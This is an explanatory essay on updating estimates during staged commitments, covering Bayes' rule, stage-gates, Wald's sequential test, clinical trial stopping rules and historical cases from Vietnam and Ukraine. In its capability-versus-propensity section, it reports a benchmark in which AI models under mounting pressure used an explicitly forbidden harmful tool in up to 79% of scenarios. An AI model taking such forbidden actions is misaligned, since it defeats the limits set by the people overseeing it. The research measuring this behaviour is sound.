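# Revising Estimates of Capability and Opposing Strength During a Staged Commitment

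## Staged commitments and the estimates they rest on

A staged commitment is an undertaking that commits resources in steps, with a chance to learn and reconsider between them. Armies, drug companies, builders and software firms work this way, mostly because nobody can know at the outset how hard the job will be. Each starts with an estimate of the difficulty, such as how long a garrison can hold out, how much a new machine can do, or how soon criminals will find a use for a product. The hard case is when the early stages show that the estimate was too low, after much of the money or many of the troops have already been committed.

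Between 1950 and 1965, four American administrations went from equipping the French in Indochina to open combat there. The New York Times, summarising the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, wrote that they raised the stakes "often more deeply than they realized at the time". In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra in phases, to businesses first so that they could deal with vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

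The decision point between two stages is called a gate. The term comes from product development, where many firms run new products through four to six stages, each of which must produce the information for the next investment decision. *The Stage-Gate® Product Innovation System*, an encyclopedia chapter on the method, assigns that decision to the senior managers who own the resources the next stage would use. According to Stage-Gate, the company that markets the method, the project team presents what it has learned, and the managers choose between go, kill, hold and recycle (send back for rework).

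A gate between stages needs enough time before it to gather evidence. For AI systems, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the interval between stages as time to watch malicious users and study possible harms, which generally takes weeks or months and sometimes years. The gate also has to keep the next stage from starting early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. The weights leaked 12 days later, so the next stage began before the company had decided to start it.

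### The estimate, the uncertainty and the decision

Suppose a staff officer estimates that a town will fall in ten days. The uncertainty is how far the truth might lie from that estimate. The town might fall in anything from four days to two months, with one chance in five that the garrison is much stronger than it looks. The decision whether to attack depends on the estimate and the uncertainty, but also on what a quick win, a long siege and staying at home would each be worth, which intelligence about the garrison cannot determine. In ordinary talk, people treat all three as one ("he's weak, so we go"), and then mistake an argument about the enemy's strength for an argument about what to do.

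Western analysts of Russia before February 2022 made two separate errors, one in their estimate and one in their confidence in it. In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a 2024 report written with Eliot Cohen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, O'Brien argues that experts grossly overestimated Russian military capability and were remarkably certain of their view. He thinks the combination held back military aid to Ukraine, since weapons seemed pointless in a war expected to end before they could matter. Even an analyst who expected a Russian victory would have had a reason to send weapons if they gave Ukraine one chance in four of holding out, but not if they gave it no chance. The verdict has its critics, and The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) points out that Cohen and O'Brien are distinguished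 military historians but not Russia specialists.

People can also share a worry and still choose differently. On 1 July 1965 George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued for a negotiated way out of Vietnam. Ball (1965), in *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam*, wrote that nobody could assure the President of beating the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, however many troops he sent. President Johnson, in *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, says that everyone in the room felt Ball's anxieties, but that most of them worried more about the results of pulling out. He also thought that Ball had offered no viable alternative. Johnson had a reputation to defend, so his account calls for some caution. If it is fair, the disagreement was less about the strength of the Viet Cong than about the consequences of leaving.

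### What an opponent can do and what it will do

Capability is what an opponent or a system can do, and intention is what an opponent means to do. Because "intention" may be too strong a word for a machine, researchers speak of its tendency or propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally contrasts what the subject can do (capability) with what it tends to do (propensity).

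Evidence about capability is usually weak evidence about intent, and vice versa, because observed behaviour depends on both. An army that stays in its barracks may be unable to attack or may be waiting for spring. A model that produces no working attack code may lack the skill or may have learned to refuse. A column of tanks on a border is good evidence that a state could invade but much poorer evidence that it will. In 2022, analysts foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine but badly misjudged how well the Russian army would fight.

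Capability and tendency also relate to success differently, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, set out formally. For a capability, more is never worse. They write the chance of success on a task as

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. At θ = b the chance is one half, and it only rises from there. A propensity can do damage at either end. Someone choosing between a sure $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500 can go wrong by being reckless or by being paralysed. So for propensities they multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit, and success is likely only in the band between.

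Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then checked whether knowing about propensities improves predictions of which test questions a model will get right, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect separation of successes from failures. It raised the score by a small amount, roughly 0.02. On six ordinary benchmarks, the gain was 0.019 when the predictor was tested on a benchmark it had not seen, and statistically indistinguishable from zero when it had trained on questions from the same benchmarks. But a test question gives a model little room to do anything but answer, and they expect propensities to matter more in long tasks where a system acts on its own.

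*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested that kind of choice. It gave each model two tools that would complete the same task, one safe and one harmful, with an explicit warning against the harmful one. The safe tool kept returning errors while messages in the scenario raised the pressure step by step. Since either tool would do the job, skill could not explain the choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model of 2025, used the harmful tool in 79.0% of scenarios. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 15.8%, and in 59.3% when the researchers gave the same tool a harmless-sounding name without changing its function or the warnings. General capability was largely unrelated to safety on this test. The scenarios were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages do not predict how often it happens in ordinary use, but a developer who had measured only skill would have learned very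 little about it. The EU's code of practice for AI has providers examine a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

### Bayes' rule and the weak-or-strong opponent

How much should a surprising result move an estimate? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is easiest to use in odds. Take two hypotheses, that the opponent is strong and that it is weak. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the new evidence, the posterior its probability afterwards. The rule for the first hypothesis is

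P(strong | result) = P(result | strong) × P(strong) / P(result)

Write the same line for "weak", divide one by the other, and P(result) cancels:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the opponent is strong than if it is weak.

For example, a planner might think the opponent is probably weak and assign a prior probability of 0.2 to its being strong. The probability that resistance continues past the plan's deadline is 0.8 if the opponent is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. The deadline passes and resistance continues. The prior odds of strong to weak were 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4, and the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of 1 to 1, so the probability that the opponent is strong rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

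Anyone who distrusts the algebra can count cases instead. Imagine 100 campaigns that all looked like this one at the start:

| | Resistance outlasts the deadline | Resistance ends in time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent strong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Opponent weak | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Of the 32 campaigns that overran, half (16) were against strong opponents. Of the 68 that finished on time, only 4 were, so finishing on time would have lowered the probability that the opponent was strong to about 0.06. The table also shows that a planner who believes the opponent is probably weak should still expect to overrun the deadline in about one campaign in three.

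The likelihood ratio also shows why behaviour can be poor evidence of strength. Suppose the opponent launched no counter-attack in the first week, and that a weak opponent would hold back with probability 0.6 and a strong one, gathering its reserves, with probability 0.5. The ratio is 0.83, so a prior probability of 0.2 that the opponent is strong falls only to 0.17.

All these probabilities are judgements. A different planner might have put the chance that a weak opponent outlasts the deadline at 0.4, which would halve the ratio. Later results will change the 0.5 again. The 0.5 alone doesn't settle whether to stop or go on, because that also depends on the losses and gains each course would now bring.

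### Sunk cost and the price of leaving

A sunk cost is money, time or lives already spent, which no later choice can recover. A prospective cost is one that a later choice can still avoid. Standard decision theory counts only prospective costs, because a sunk cost is the same under every remaining option.

Suppose a firm plans a plant that will cost $50 million and expects it to be worth $60 million. After the firm has spent $20 million, the market weakens, and the finished plant now looks to be worth only $25 million. Finishing would cost another $30 million, so the firm should stop. But ignoring sunk costs can also mean continuing. If the new estimate were $35 million, the firm should finish, because it would lose $15 million overall instead of the $20 million it would lose by stopping.

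The consequences of withdrawal still lie ahead, but a planner who has just learned to ignore sunk costs may mistakenly ignore them too. Soldiers' deaths are a sunk cost in the technical sense, but they may have changed how leaving would affect a government at home or its standing with allies. One way to separate past losses from future consequences is to imagine a successor who takes over the position tomorrow and had no part in creating it. The successor can disregard the losses so far but would still face the consequences of withdrawing.

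Ball foresaw this, warning that large casualties would start "a well-nigh irreversible process". After that, the United States could not stop short of its full objectives without national humiliation, and he thought humiliation was more likely than achieving them. He granted that a compromise had short-term disadvantages, but believed his colleagues greatly exaggerated them. Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online (National Archives Site)* reproduces his suggestion that, instead of leaving altogether, the United States might shrink its defended area to what a limited force could hold. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, thought withdrawal would do far more harm than Ball did. He said that if the communist world saw America abandon a commitment, he did not know where it would stop.

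A planner who discovers an underestimate before the first stage only has to change a number, but one who discovers it afterwards has already committed resources and reputation to the plan and can't change course without loss. Waiting can increase the loss, because the opponent uses the time. Germany's 1941 campaign against the Soviet Union is the classic case. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia’s Invasion of Ukraine*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes a more recent one, a Russian plan to invade over ten days and then occupy the country. The Russians achieved a 12-to-1 advantage in forces north of Kyiv, but they had no fallback plan when speed failed to deliver the capital, and their positions steadily worsened as Ukraine mobilised. RUSI judges the lack of a fallback to be the plan's greatest deficiency. It relies on data from the Ukrainian General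 Staff and asks readers to treat the study as testimony, so its account of Russian planning may not be definitive. According to the study, Russia then turned to the Donbas, in the east, and had more success there, so revising the plan was still worthwhile despite the losses caused by doing it late.

### When the estimate is too high

A planner who has underestimated an opponent once can make the opposite mistake by assuming the worst from then on. Western analysts overestimated Russia, even though Russian planners had expected too little of Ukraine. On O'Brien's account, some of Ukraine's friends kept hesitating over advanced weapons after the war had begun, partly because they thought Russian forces would overrun the country before the weapons could be used. The aim is an accurate estimate, which is sometimes lower than the previous one.

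Technology firms can err on this side as well. In 2019 OpenAI feared that people would use its language model GPT-2 to produce fake news and spam, so it released four sizes of the model over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) to 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI's staff monitored public forums during this period. They found people with little technical understanding discussing misuse, but no sign that anyone was building anything. They concluded that threats from less skilled actors were "not as immediate as we previously thought". This revision looks sound for those actors, since amateurs who were seriously attempting misuse would probably have left traces on the forums. The paper did not extend it to governments and sophisticated criminal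 groups, which are much harder to observe. Finding no such traces is about as likely whether or not an intelligence agency is working on misuse elsewhere, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the estimate for those groups should have stayed roughly where it was.

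## Recording the estimate and setting gates before the first stage

Before the first stage, it helps to make a short record of what the planner expects and which results would count against those expectations. Without one, the planner can make almost any result fit the plan afterwards. If a town that should have fallen in ten days holds out for three weeks, the planner can blame rain or guns that arrived late. Some of these excuses will be true, which makes them hard to argue with.

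### What to write down

Planners first record the estimate as a range with probabilities. The staff officer who expected the town to fall in ten days might put the chance of its falling at 5% by day 4, 50% by day 10, 68% by day 14 and 95% by day 60, and the chance of a strong garrison at 20%. If the plan's deadline is day 14, whoever supplies the army will want to know that there is a 32% chance the town will hold out longer.

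The next items to record are the assumptions on which the plan depends. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a method that the RAND Corporation developed for the US Army. They count an assumption as important if the plan would have to change significantly if it proved false. Organisations rarely list such assumptions, so someone has to find them through documents and interviews. The list should also include assumptions that look safe. The Army once assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe, and few planners would have picked the disappearance of the Soviet threat as the most likely reason for that assumption to fail.

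Each assumption needs a dated prediction that an observer can check. Dewar and colleagues call the event to watch for a signpost, and one of their examples is Royal Dutch/Shell, an oil company that was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field. The plan assumed that gas prices would hold, which depended on an informal European agreement to leave no more than 35% of the market to Soviet oil and gas. Because Shell's planners couldn't observe future prices, they looked to Soviet politics and named the people likely to lead a reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1985 Gorbachev made an economist on Shell's list his chief economic adviser.

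For the siege, the officer might record the following, with a probability for each result under both hypotheses:

| Assumption | Prediction | Chance of a miss if garrison weak | Chance of a miss if garrison strong | Likelihood ratio of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The garrison can't withstand a two-week assault | The town falls by day 14 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| The garrison is short of shells | Its guns fire half as often by day 7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
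| No relief force is near | No new enemy unit appears by day 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| The supply road carries 300 lorries a day | Observers count 300 a day in the first week | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

These probabilities are guesses, but the officer makes them before knowing the results and so can't adjust them to fit. The last row has a ratio of 1 because a failing road, though it may be a good reason to change the plan, is not evidence about the garrison.

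The record should also state which result would show an underestimate. Here it is a town still holding on day 14, perhaps with its guns still firing at the old rate. One sign is rarely conclusive. Dewar and colleagues asked what would show that the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman, and concluded that even UN intervention in each of the next seven conflicts would leave room for doubt. They prefer to have several signs for each assumption, and to choose signs that an opponent would find hard to fake.

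The last entry records who has the authority to stop the next stage, who their deputy is, and what happens if neither responds. A sensible default is to delay the next stage.

### Fixed triggers and judgement at the gate

A fixed trigger halts the next stage when a measurement crosses a threshold set in advance. Without one, the people at the gate decide by weighing whatever they know on the day. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, found that most cancer researchers of the time worked without a fixed rule. Researchers in 33 of the 40 trials he surveyed had analysed results while the trial was still running, but of the 38 trials whose researchers answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

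The case for triggers is that people committed to a course explain away bad news. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997) tested remedies in experiments with senior executives, who tended to keep backing failing products. Better information did little to change this, and neither did rules the executives set for themselves at launch. The two remedies that worked best were committing at launch to a predetermined rule and bringing in a new decision-maker. The new decision-maker did marginally better, but neither remedy removed the bias completely. So it may be unwise to let whoever writes a plan also write its triggers.

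But a trigger can measure the wrong thing. "Stop if the town still holds on day 14" would halt the advance even if the town held only because a flood had washed out a bridge. It would let the advance continue if the garrison slipped away intact on day 12 to fight at the next town. A trigger tied to the forums that OpenAI monitored for GPT-2 would have missed intelligence agencies. A person at the gate can notice such things, but the same freedom to judge lets a committed commander find an excuse to continue every time.

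Clinical trials now combine preset limits with judgment. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) recommends that researchers specify stopping limits in advance and that an independent monitoring board treat them as guidelines. The board sees the interim results and advises the sponsor. In SHINE, a trial of intensive glucose control after a stroke, the limits for giving up on the treatment were explicitly non-binding, and the trial stopped after the fourth interim analysis with 1,151 of 1,400 patients enrolled.

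For a war or a product release, the default probably needs to be stronger than advice, because the people being advised are often the ones who made the plan. Crossing the trigger could halt the next stage unless someone other than the plan's author gives written reasons to continue. Anyone may still revise a trigger that turns out to be badly chosen, but should do so before the next result arrives.

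### Safety margins

A trigger set at the feared level goes off too late. Suppose an assault will fail if the garrison grows to 3,000 men. Reinforcements arrive at 200 a week, intelligence reports are three weeks old, and halting the assault takes another week. The garrison can grow by 800 men in those four weeks, so even if the reports were accurate, the commander would have to act when they showed 2,200. If the reports can also be 400 men too low, the trigger should be set at a reported strength of 1,800. AI developers have to make the same allowances when they set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards.

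Late evidence is common even in well-run tests. In Pocock's example of a lymphoma trial, a tumour could take weeks to respond, so he suggests allowing a fixed period of perhaps three months. An analysis due in January would then have to wait until April, while more patients entered the trial. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) mentions a similar problem in American weapons testing, where scoring one test can take longer than the interval before the next. Planners then have to lengthen the interval or widen the margin.

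The trigger at 1,800 leaves a margin for error, but it will sometimes stop an assault on a garrison that would never have reached 3,000. How wide to make the margin depends on how harmful a needless halt would be compared with a failed assault.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The best-known answer to how many surprises should prompt a revised estimate came out of naval gunnery tests in the Second World War. A Navy captain objected to tests of a fixed length because a seasoned ordnance officer could often see after a few hundred rounds that there was no need to finish, according to an account quoted in QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*. The statistician Abraham Wald turned that judgment into a rule for when to stop testing, which he published after two years of wartime secrecy as *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

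The planner first chooses two error rates. α is the chance of concluding that a weak opponent is strong, and β the chance of concluding that a strong opponent is weak. The running likelihood ratio starts at 1. After each result the planner multiplies it by that result's own ratio and compares it with two limits:

- at or above (1 − β)/α, stop and conclude "strong"
- at or below β/(1 − α), stop and conclude "weak"
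- in between, collect another result.

Any sequence of results that ends at the upper limit, A, is at least A times as probable with a strong opponent as with a weak one. The test concludes "strong" with probability 1 − β when the opponent is strong and α when the opponent is weak, so adding up all such sequences gives 1 − β ≥ Aα. A can therefore be at most (1 − β)/α. The same reasoning at the lower limit, B, gives β ≤ B(1 − α), so B is at least β/(1 − α). Wald set his limits equal to these two bounds.

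With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the upper limit is 0.90/0.05 = 18 and the lower is 0.10/0.95, about 0.105. In this example, the besieged town is the first of several along a road, all held by the same army. Each town outlasts its deadline with probability 0.8 if the army is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Each town that outlasts its deadline therefore multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each that falls in time multiplies it by 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. If the first two towns outlast their deadlines, the ratio is 16, still below the upper limit. If the third does too, the ratio reaches 64 and the test stops with the conclusion that the army is strong. If the first two towns fall in time, the ratio drops to 0.0625, low enough to conclude that the army is weak. If the first town outlasts its deadline and the second falls in time, the ratio returns to 1.

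Because the ratio jumps from 16 to 64, it overshoots the limit of 18, and the real error rates differ from the chosen ones. In this example they are lower, at about 1.5% for a false alarm and 6.2% for a missed strong opponent. The test needs 4.5 towns on average if the army is strong and 3.2 if it is weak. In general, Wald's limits don't guarantee both chosen error rates. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, give the upper bounds that do hold, which with these inputs are 5.6% for false alarms, 10.5% for misses, and 15% for the two together. Limits of 1/α and β, here 20 and 0.10, keep both errors within the chosen rates, and on this road they would lead to the same decisions. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026), a design for online experiments, keeps Wald's limits but measures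 the resulting error rates instead of assuming them.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that the sequential probability ratio test, with its limits set exactly for a given pair of error rates, needs no more observations on average than any other test with error rates as low. The proof assumes that one of the two hypotheses is true and that the results are independent. Two towns that held out because of the same week of rain are not independent results, so they should not count as two surprises.

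The truth may also lie between the hypotheses. If each town on the road had an even chance of overrunning, the test would still reach a verdict after six towns on average, although *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* warns that a test might never end in such cases. But the road may have fewer than six towns, and the verdict would be "strong" only two times in five. Wojton and colleagues cite a military handbook that advises testers to budget for the longest test they can allow, because a test can easily exceed a budget based on its expected stopping point.

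Wald's rule also does not use the prior. With prior odds of 1 to 4, two overruns raise the odds that the army is strong to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8, but the test still requires a result from another town. Many commanders would rather halt there, and they might be right. *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (2017) points out that minimising the number of observations at fixed error rates may be the wrong aim for a decision rule. The alternative is to derive the trigger from what would be gained and lost by stopping.

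### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

Most organisations that review results at a gate ask at every review whether the latest figures look too bad to be due to chance, rather than computing a running likelihood ratio. Clinical researchers test this with the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatments are equal. By convention a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant, so a single test of two equal treatments gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

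Each additional look at the data raises the probability of a false alarm. Five tests on separate data would give at least one false alarm 23% of the time. Looks at accumulating data overlap, so the probability rises more slowly, but by Pocock's figures it still reaches 14% after five looks and 19% after ten. Ciolino and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated trial of two equally good treatments. With 143 patients in each group, 45 had done well in one and 29 in the other, a gap of 16 patients with a p-value of 0.042. By the end of the trial, the groups were much larger but the gap was still 16, and the p-value was 0.212.

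A likelihood ratio with a fixed limit doesn't have this problem. If the opponent is weak, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however often the planner checks. Fischer and Ramdas derive this from Ville's inequality. A commander who requires a ratio of 20 can therefore check it every evening, and the chance that a weak opponent ever produces that ratio is still at most 5%.

Trials that use p-values need stricter limits. For five equally spaced looks, the uncorrected false-alarm rate and two standard corrections are:

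| Look | Chance of a false alarm so far, using 0.05 each time | Pocock limit | O'Brien–Fleming limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.0158 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.0158 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.0158 | 0.041 |

Both corrections hold the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Pocock applies the same limit at every look. In his lymphoma example, 31 of 59 patients on one drug combination had responded by the fifth look, against 23 of 67 on the other. The difference would have passed a single test at 0.05 but missed his limit of 0.0158, and he called it interesting but inconclusive. O'Brien and Fleming make the required difference, measured in standard errors, proportional to 1/√I, where I is the amount of information so far. With five looks, the required difference at the first is therefore √5, or about 2.2, times that at the last.

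The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires few extra patients. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy* describes a kidney-treatment trial that planned for 560 patients instead of 546 to allow three looks at the data. The rule suits medicine, where early results vary widely and stopping too soon can leave doctors with a wrong answer for years. It suits an invasion less well, because stopping usually does the least harm after the first stage, and a rule that hardly ever calls for a stop there loses much of the benefit of having a gate. Pocock's constant limit, or an even looser early limit, may be better when a missed warning would do more harm than a needless pause.

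Both rules depend on a fixed timetable, but gates tend to slip. Alpha spending handles this by setting in advance how much of the 5% the trial can use by any point. If t is the share of the planned information collected so far, the rule might be 0.05t². That allows 0.0125 by the halfway point, or 0.018 if the review slips to 60%. The statistician then calculates the limit for that look from the allowance. A Brazilian trial of clot removal after strokes used alpha spending, with its first look planned at a quarter of the patients. The limit at that look was a one-sided p-value of 0.0125 and the result was 0.004, so the investigators stopped recruiting. The decision was based on 174 patients, but 221 had entered the trial by the time recruitment ended.

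## How far to move the estimate after a surprise

In the example of the weak-or-strong opponent, one missed deadline raised the probability that the opponent was strong from 0.2 to 0.5. Suppose a second surprise follows, in which an intelligence analyst reports that the opponent has far more men than the plan assumed. The analyst would send such a report with probability 0.8 if the opponent is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, so the likelihood ratio is again 4. If the analyst counted cooking fires and had heard nothing about the deadline, the report is fresh evidence, and the planner multiplies as before:

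1 × (0.8 / 0.2) = 4, so P(strong) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

But the analyst may have had no new information, and may have heard about the missed deadline and concluded that the opponent must have more men. In that case, the report would have arrived whether the opponent was strong or weak, so the planner should keep the estimate at 0.5.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Say the analyst goes by the missed deadline nine times in ten and looks at something new the tenth time. Once the deadline has passed, the probability of the report is

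- 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 if the opponent is strong
- 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 if the opponent is weak.

The ratio is 0.98 / 0.92, about 1.07, so the planner moves from 0.5 to 0.52. If the analyst looked at something new half the time, the ratio would be 1.5 and the planner would move to 0.6.

A report from this analyst is much stronger evidence when it contradicts what the missed deadline suggests, because the analyst must then have looked at something new. The probability that the analyst reports few men is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 if the opponent is strong and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 if it is weak. The ratio is one quarter, the same as if the analyst had never heard of the deadline, so the planner's probability that the opponent is strong falls from 0.5 back to 0.2.

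### Bad luck, a wrong number or a wrong model

A missed deadline may be bad luck. In this example, one weak opponent in five outlasts the deadline, so the plan can overrun even if the original estimate was sound. Or the model may be sound except for one number. For example, the garrison may fight as the planner expected but have twice as many shells as estimated. Finally, the model itself may be wrong. If a tunnel supplies the town, for instance, the size of its stores hardly matters.

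A surprise may come from bad luck, a wrong number or a wrong model, and each calls for a different response. After bad luck, the plan can stand. A wrong number may only require more men or more time, but if the model is wrong, more men in the same positions may achieve nothing. The planner can seldom identify the cause from one surprise. Later results help, because bad luck produces errors in both directions, while a wrong number produces errors in the same direction until somebody corrects it. A commander who has corrected the number twice and still sees errors in the same direction should suspect the model.

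Bayes' rule only divides probability among the hypotheses on the planner's list, so we add a third, "replenished", to "weak" and "strong". A replenished opponent gets new troops from a neighbouring state every night to replace its losses, so it outlasts every deadline. The opponent is in fact replenished, but the planner thinks this far-fetched and gives it a prior of 0.001, with 0.8 for weak and 0.199 for strong.

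To update three hypotheses, the planner multiplies each prior by the probability of the results under that hypothesis, then divides by the total. After ten missed deadlines in a row, the products are:

- weak: 0.8 × 0.2¹⁰, which is practically zero
- strong: 0.199 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.0214
- replenished: 0.001 × 1¹⁰ = 0.001

The total is 0.0224, so the planner is now 96% sure that the opponent is strong, which is wrong, and gives the truth less than 5%. The arithmetic contains no mistake. Each missed deadline is only 1.25 times as probable with a replenished opponent as with a strong one, and it takes 24 of them to overcome prior odds of 199 to 1. A planner who had started with 0.05 for replenished (and 0.15 for strong) would have got there in five:

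| Missed deadlines in a row | P(replenished), prior 0.001 | P(replenished), prior 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.76 |
| 24 | 0.52 | 0.99 |

The planner could also look for better evidence, such as a headcount, because missed deadlines hardly distinguish a strong opponent from a replenished one. Suppose the opposing force is as large at the end of a month's fighting as at the start with probability 0.9 if it is replenished and 0.3 if it is merely strong. Each such count favors replenishment by a likelihood ratio of 3, and five of them would overcome the odds of 199 to 1 against it.

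If the prior had been exactly zero, no evidence could have raised it. And if something happens that every hypothesis on the list rules out, Bayes' rule can't be applied, because it requires dividing zero by zero. *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) offers a theory that covers such cases. Its decision maker adopts the belief closest to the old one among those that fit what happened. People can differ in which belief they count as closest, so two planners who held the same view before the shock can reasonably hold different ones after it. A more modest precaution is to set aside a few per cent of the probability at the start for explanations nobody has thought of. The planner can't calculate with that reserve, since an unknown explanation makes no predictions, but it is a reason to look for new explanations when the known ones keep failing.

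### Stock and replacement rate

Replacements need a separate calculation, because armies tend to count what they destroy. Suppose the opponent starts with 100 guns and the attackers destroy 10 a week. The attackers expect to finish in ten weeks. But the opponent's factories deliver 8 new guns a week, so the stock falls by only 2 a week and will last 50 weeks. After ten weeks the attackers have destroyed 100 guns, as many as the opponent started with, and still face 80. If the factories delivered 10 a week, the attackers would face 100 guns for as long as deliveries continued at that rate. German staffs who counted Soviet divisions in 1941 had the same problem.

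In general,

guns left = starting stock + (deliveries − losses per week) × weeks

The tally of destroyed guns measures only losses. The attackers need a separate count of the remaining guns to work out deliveries. If observers count 92 guns after four weeks and the tally is 40, then deliveries are (92 − 100 + 40) / 4 = 8 a week.

Small errors in the count matter a lot. If the count could be off by 10 guns in either direction, deliveries might be anything from 5.5 to 10.5 guns a week. At the low end the guns run out after about 22 weeks, and at the high end they never do. The count also can't show whether the gunners' tally is accurate. If they had claimed 10 guns a week but destroyed only 2, and no new guns had arrived, the observers would also have counted 92. The expected number of guns next month is the same in both cases, but bombing the factories would help only if new guns were arriving.

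### How far people move

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a planner should move the estimate. Psychologists have compared this with how people actually revise their estimates since the 1960s, and Ward Edwards reviewed the early experiments in a 1968 chapter, now reprinted as *Conservatism in human information processing* (2013). EPFL, a Swiss technical university, describes an experiment of this type in which one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. The task is to estimate the probability that this is the mostly red bag.

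Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. Four of the eight reds cancel the four blues, and the other four give odds of (7/3)⁴, about 30 to 1, or a probability of 0.97. Most people said about 0.7, which is the right answer after one red chip.

Edwards wrote that, as a first approximation, it takes two to five observations to move people as far as one should. Three missed deadlines should take our planner from 0.2 to 0.94, but someone who needs three observations to move as far as one should take them would reach only 0.5. Edwards thought the main cause was a failure to combine evidence, since people understood what each observation meant on its own. If so, an easy remedy is to judge the likelihood ratio of each surprise separately and do the multiplication on paper.

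*Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) found that people came closer to the correct answer when each observation was less informative. For decades, hardly anybody tested whether people would overshoot the correct answer if the observations were weaker still. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) cites a survey of 21 papers in which no single observation of this kind was weaker than a chip drawn from a bag split 60 to 40.

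Researchers ran an experiment with 500 people recruited online. A computer chose one of two decks of cards with equal probability. One deck had more diamonds than spades, and the other had the reverse proportion. Each participant saw one card from the chosen deck and gave the probability that it came from each deck. The experiment tested 16 strengths of evidence, from decks split almost evenly to decks with about 95% of one suit. Nearly everyone revised their estimates in the right direction, but participants treated very weak evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and very strong evidence as about two-thirds as strong. They switched from overestimating the evidence to underestimating it at decks with 64% of one suit, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

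Augenblick and colleagues explain this by supposing that people know which way a piece of news points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they shade their guess towards something middling. If S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the average participant behaved as if it were

0.88 × S^0.76

Under that formula, our planner would treat the missed deadline's ratio of 4 as 3.1 and raise the estimate from 0.2 to 0.44 instead of 0.5. Ten rumours from the front, each with a ratio of only 1.05, should together raise it from 0.2 to 0.29. If the planner inflated each one as the formula predicts, they would raise it to 0.38, nearly as far as the missed deadline would. This probably exaggerates the rumours' effect, because the formula describes reactions to one card, and the participants reacted less to several cards than to a single card of the same total strength. The calculation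 also wouldn't apply to a planner who ignores rumours.

The pattern also appears outside card decks. Another 500 people, all basketball fans, estimated a team's chance of winning as a game went on. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket is weak evidence of the result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Prices in betting markets and of options on American shares similarly move too much while the outcome is far off and too little near the end. In an earlier version of the paper, which Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler circulated in 2023, participants could also buy evidence, and they bought too much weak evidence and too little strong evidence. A staff with a limited number of reconnaissance flights may well make the same mistake.

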